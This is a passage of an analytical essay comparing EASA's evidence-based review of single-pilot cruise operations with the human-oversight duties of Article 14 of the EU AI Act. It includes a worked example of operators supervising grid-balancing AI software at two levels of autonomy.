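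EASA requires an "equivalent or higher level of safety" before it changes the rules. It commissioned a study from a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre. The group reviewed earlier work, surveyed pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran two simulator experiments.

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes tests in which nine crews flew an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The senior pilot left the cockpit and the other flew alone. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill while the weather closed Lisbon, the most likely diversion airport. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed in succession. The pilot flying could call the senior pilot back at any time, but the senior pilot then had to wait 15 minutes before touching anything or joining in decisions, to allow for sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking.

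Most pilots coped with the workload when the passenger fell ill, typically rating the mental demand at 3 or 4 out of 10. The hydraulic failures were harder, and three of the nine pilots rated the mental demand between 8 and 10, though another rated it close to zero. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot while dealing with the first failure and noticed only because an alarm sounded.

The pilots had more trouble with decisions. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying diverted without waiting for the senior colleague to return and recover, and in four of those the crew later corrected the choice of airport. One pilot had chosen Lisbon without noticing that it had closed. Others waited too long. One flew on towards Iceland, away from airports in Britain, until his captain was ready, although the aircraft's warning was to land as soon as possible.

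The waiting rule also worked badly. Five of the nine returning pilots broke it in the medical scenario and six in the hydraulic one. They had been awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar, so they had no grogginess to recover from and little reason to wait. Pilots who had been asleep might obey the rule more often, but they might also overestimate their alertness, since people judge their own sleep inertia poorly.

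Both scenarios began with one pilot alone, so the trials can't show how many of the mistakes a full crew would have made. In one crew, the captain had returned to his seat but still chose Lisbon at first because he had missed the notice that the airport was closed. The researchers used the trials to find possible hazards and did not estimate how often they would occur.

The other experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, looked at fatigue and boredom. The workload was comfortable or lower, but 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. This is the monitoring problem that Bainbridge described. In the proposal's favour, crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut a solo period short. However, the resting pilot was already awake and back in the cockpit when the fire began, and few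 crews took part.

### What would replace the second pilot

A pilot who falls ill or asleep normally has a colleague in the next seat. In a 1971 simulation that Rutten and colleagues cite in their final report, pilots took 90 seconds on average to notice that the other pilot was subtly incapacitated. If a flight attendant checked on a lone pilot every 15 minutes, the average delay would be seven and a half minutes, five times as long, and the attendant might miss subtle signs. Cargo flights often have no attendants.

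Sensors could monitor pilots continuously, but the researchers found no single instrument that detects every form of incapacitation, and they doubted that pilots would accept electrodes. Software could look for illogical inputs, but pilots make few inputs during cruise. Train drivers must regularly respond to a device that checks they are alert, and a similar device might work in a cockpit if it did not distract the pilot or raise too many false alarms.

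The researchers put the probability of sudden, complete incapacitation among pilots aged 55 to 65 at about one in a million. If that is an hourly rate, the backup formed by the detector, the autopilot and the resting pilot could fail in at most one in a thousand such emergencies without exceeding the usual limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Nobody has shown that a backup that includes a sleeping pilot is that reliable.

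A sleeping pilot is also vulnerable if the cabin loses pressure. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. The resting pilot would have to wake, understand the danger and put on an oxygen mask in that time. The pilot flying would have to stay strapped in throughout the solo period, even though healthy pilots go a little over two hours between toilet breaks on average.

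The researchers found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checking, in which each pilot catches the other's slips. Software could check some predictable tasks, but not every decision. For the rest, the pilot flying would have to check their own work.

### The 2025 conclusion and what followed

In June 2025, EASA concluded that the evidence did not sufficiently show that one pilot flying alone in the cruise would be as safe as current two-pilot operation. It did not find that the practice is unsafe. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of several planned systems, including those for detecting pilot incapacitation, so they could not judge how well these would work. Because EASA required evidence of equivalent safety, the missing information counted against the proposal.

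EASA now wants to develop a "smart cockpit", with systems that reduce workload and monitor the crew, and to use it first on flights with two pilots. This order is sensible because whenever a pilot notices that a colleague is drowsy, engineers could check whether the system detected it too. Such flights would reveal less about how tired or bored a pilot becomes when flying alone.

EASA moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030 before the study ended (Goytia, 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*), so the two-pilot rule remains in force.

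The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks the single-pilot concept has stalled "for the time being at least", according to FLYER. In a statement quoted in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*, pilots called the result "not a final verdict" and warned against trading safety for "commercial convenience". Tim Perry of the Air Line Pilots Association told regulators in North America that having two pilots on the flight deck is safest. These groups have jobs to protect, but the study supports their main objection.

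Pilots in the A350 trials raised a problem with allowing airlines longer flights because crews could rest during the cruise. Waking a colleague early might mean that the crew could no longer legally reach its destination, which would give the pilot flying a strong reason not to ask for help.

Crews can also breach the conditions that allow them to fly with fewer pilots. In September 2026, the FAA withdrew exemptions that had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. *FAA verwirft Sonderregelung für Citation-Jets* (2026), a German news report, cites widespread breaches of the operating conditions and fatal accidents as background. Flying a small jet alone is very different from flying an airliner while a second pilot sleeps on board, but both depend on crews following the conditions.

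### What Article 14 requires

The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. As Sharma and Pursiainen explain, these include AI safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. A safety component is a part whose failure could endanger people or property. The Act allows such systems to run automatically, but people must be able to oversee them.

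Article 14 is mainly addressed to the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. The provider must choose oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the user to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

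- understand what it can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it, so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 14 doesn't specify a number of people for any other check. National or EU law can waive the two-person requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the most likely uses of the technology.

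The word "separately" matters because a second checker may otherwise defer to the first, as happened at UCSF. The Act's introductory text allows one of the two to be the person operating the system and suggests that automatic records of the separate checks could be enough. Such records would show that two people confirmed the match, but not whether each looked carefully.

Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must also report serious incidents, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.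 A near miss would not qualify, whereas the US guidance on control incidents has a separate category for near misses.

### Later dates and missing standards

These duties were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, including those for critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. This could matter for control rooms, which often keep equipment for decades.

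The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, citing the late arrival of standards and guidance. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC had missed their original 2025 deadline for the technical standards supporting the Act, including work on human oversight. Companies don't have to use these standards, but once the Commission formally recognises one, a provider that follows it can presume it meets the matching legal duty. Without a recognised standard, each provider has to decide for itself what "commensurate" means.

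Sharma and Pursiainen cite a 2024 international specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, on whether people can observe a system, take control of it in time and verify that this works. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable in critical infrastructure only if people can still monitor and interrupt the system and keep authority over the most serious decisions.

Article 14 does not apply directly to airliners because the EU regulates aviation separately. However, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules on AI. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that EASA is moving towards aviation-specific requirements.

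### Where each rule puts the burden of proof

EASA compares the proposed crew with an existing one, so manufacturers have to show that every useful thing the second pilot does will still happen. They fail if the evidence is missing. The AI Act requires no such comparison, so a provider can satisfy Article 14 without showing that its system and overseer together are as safe as the people who did the job before. For critical infrastructure, the provider also carries out the required assessment without an outside body.

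The aviation rule is less exact than it sounds, because "equivalent safety" is not a number either. The study also did not measure how often two pilots make the errors that worried the researchers. The rule can delay a real improvement that is hard to prove. But EASA's question is narrow, because it is judging one well-understood job. The AI Act covers everything from power networks to recruitment software, so a single staffing ratio or error limit would make little sense.

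### One control room at two levels of autonomy

Suppose an electricity company buys AI software that relieves overloaded power lines by switching current onto other routes. At the lower level of autonomy, the software proposes 40 changes in an eight-hour shift, and one operator approves or rejects each. At the higher level, it makes 400 smaller changes per shift by itself while the operator monitors it. If a careful check takes three minutes, checking every change would take two hours at the lower level and 20 hours, or two and a half shifts, at the higher one.

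| What the operator must be able to do | Software proposes, operator approves | Software acts, operator monitors | What Article 14 leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understand and monitor | Compare each proposal with the state of the network | Notice a bad change among 400 | How many changes one person may oversee |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Avoid approving by habit | Avoid assuming that no alarm means no problem | Whether training is enough, or the company must test the result |
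| Interpret the output | Read the reasons for a proposal | Read a record of changes already made | How much explanation the operator needs, and how quickly |
| Override or reverse | Reject the proposal | Undo the change before other lines overload | What to do when the operator cannot react in time |
| Stop the software safely | Switch it off and plan by hand | Stop it without leaving a change half finished | Who then runs the network, and with how much practice |

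The higher level clearly needs different oversight, since the operator can no longer check everything. The company could employ three operators per shift, let one operator review only the changes that affect hospitals, or ask the provider to prevent the software from ever disconnecting a hospital's last supply line. Each might be "commensurate", and an inspector would have no figure for choosing among them.

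The provider may have to set the number. Its instructions must describe the oversight measures, so they could limit each operator to one network or to a certain number of changes an hour. A deployer that ignored such a limit would breach Article 26. If the instructions include no limit, the provider and the deployer can each blame the other when an overloaded operator misses something. If the electricity company switches to the higher level itself, and the provider had not planned for this, the company may take on the provider's legal duties.

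Some faults spread too fast for any operator to react, as in the 1965 blackout, so the software has to respond by itself within limits that people have set in advance. This seems compatible with Article 14, but the operator's right to override would then be of little use for any single action, and human supervision would depend almost entirely on those limits.

### Does the duty ask too much of overseers?

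Ben Green of the University of Michigan (not the consultant who criticised the 94% figure) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people cannot do what these policies expect. He also thinks the policies can make matters worse, because a human overseer makes a faulty system look acceptable.

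Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier make a narrower criticism in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025). Article 14 obliges providers to help overseers remain aware of automation bias, but the bias also depends on the system's design and on working conditions, and an authority would find it hard to enforce awareness. Awareness is also a weak defence, since the radiologists who missed rare cancers already knew they were supposed to find them.

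Article 14 also binds the provider, who has to design a system that people can effectively oversee. Elsewhere, the Act requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. The built-in limit on disconnecting hospitals is a measure of this kind. Liu and Xu (2025) similarly argue in *Human-controllable AI* that control is meaningful only if the design lets human decisions take effect. On this reading, if a competent, well-trained operator can't oversee 400 changes in a shift, the fault lies with the provider or the deployer rather than the operator.

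This reply is right about the text, but it works only if somebody finds out what operators can do. Article 14 does not expressly require a provider to measure how many errors operators catch. A provider could therefore assume that operators will react correctly, much as Boeing assumed pilots would. Green's remedy resembles the aviation rule. He wants an agency to present evidence that people can perform the proposed oversight before the agency adopts the algorithm.

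EASA's study took years, so an equally long study of every high-risk system would be impractical. For the control room, the company could run a smaller test, simulating shifts at both levels and planting 20 dangerous changes in each. If operators caught 18 at the lower level and nine at the higher one, the company would have good reason to keep the software at the lower level until better limits or more staff enabled operators to catch as many at the higher one.
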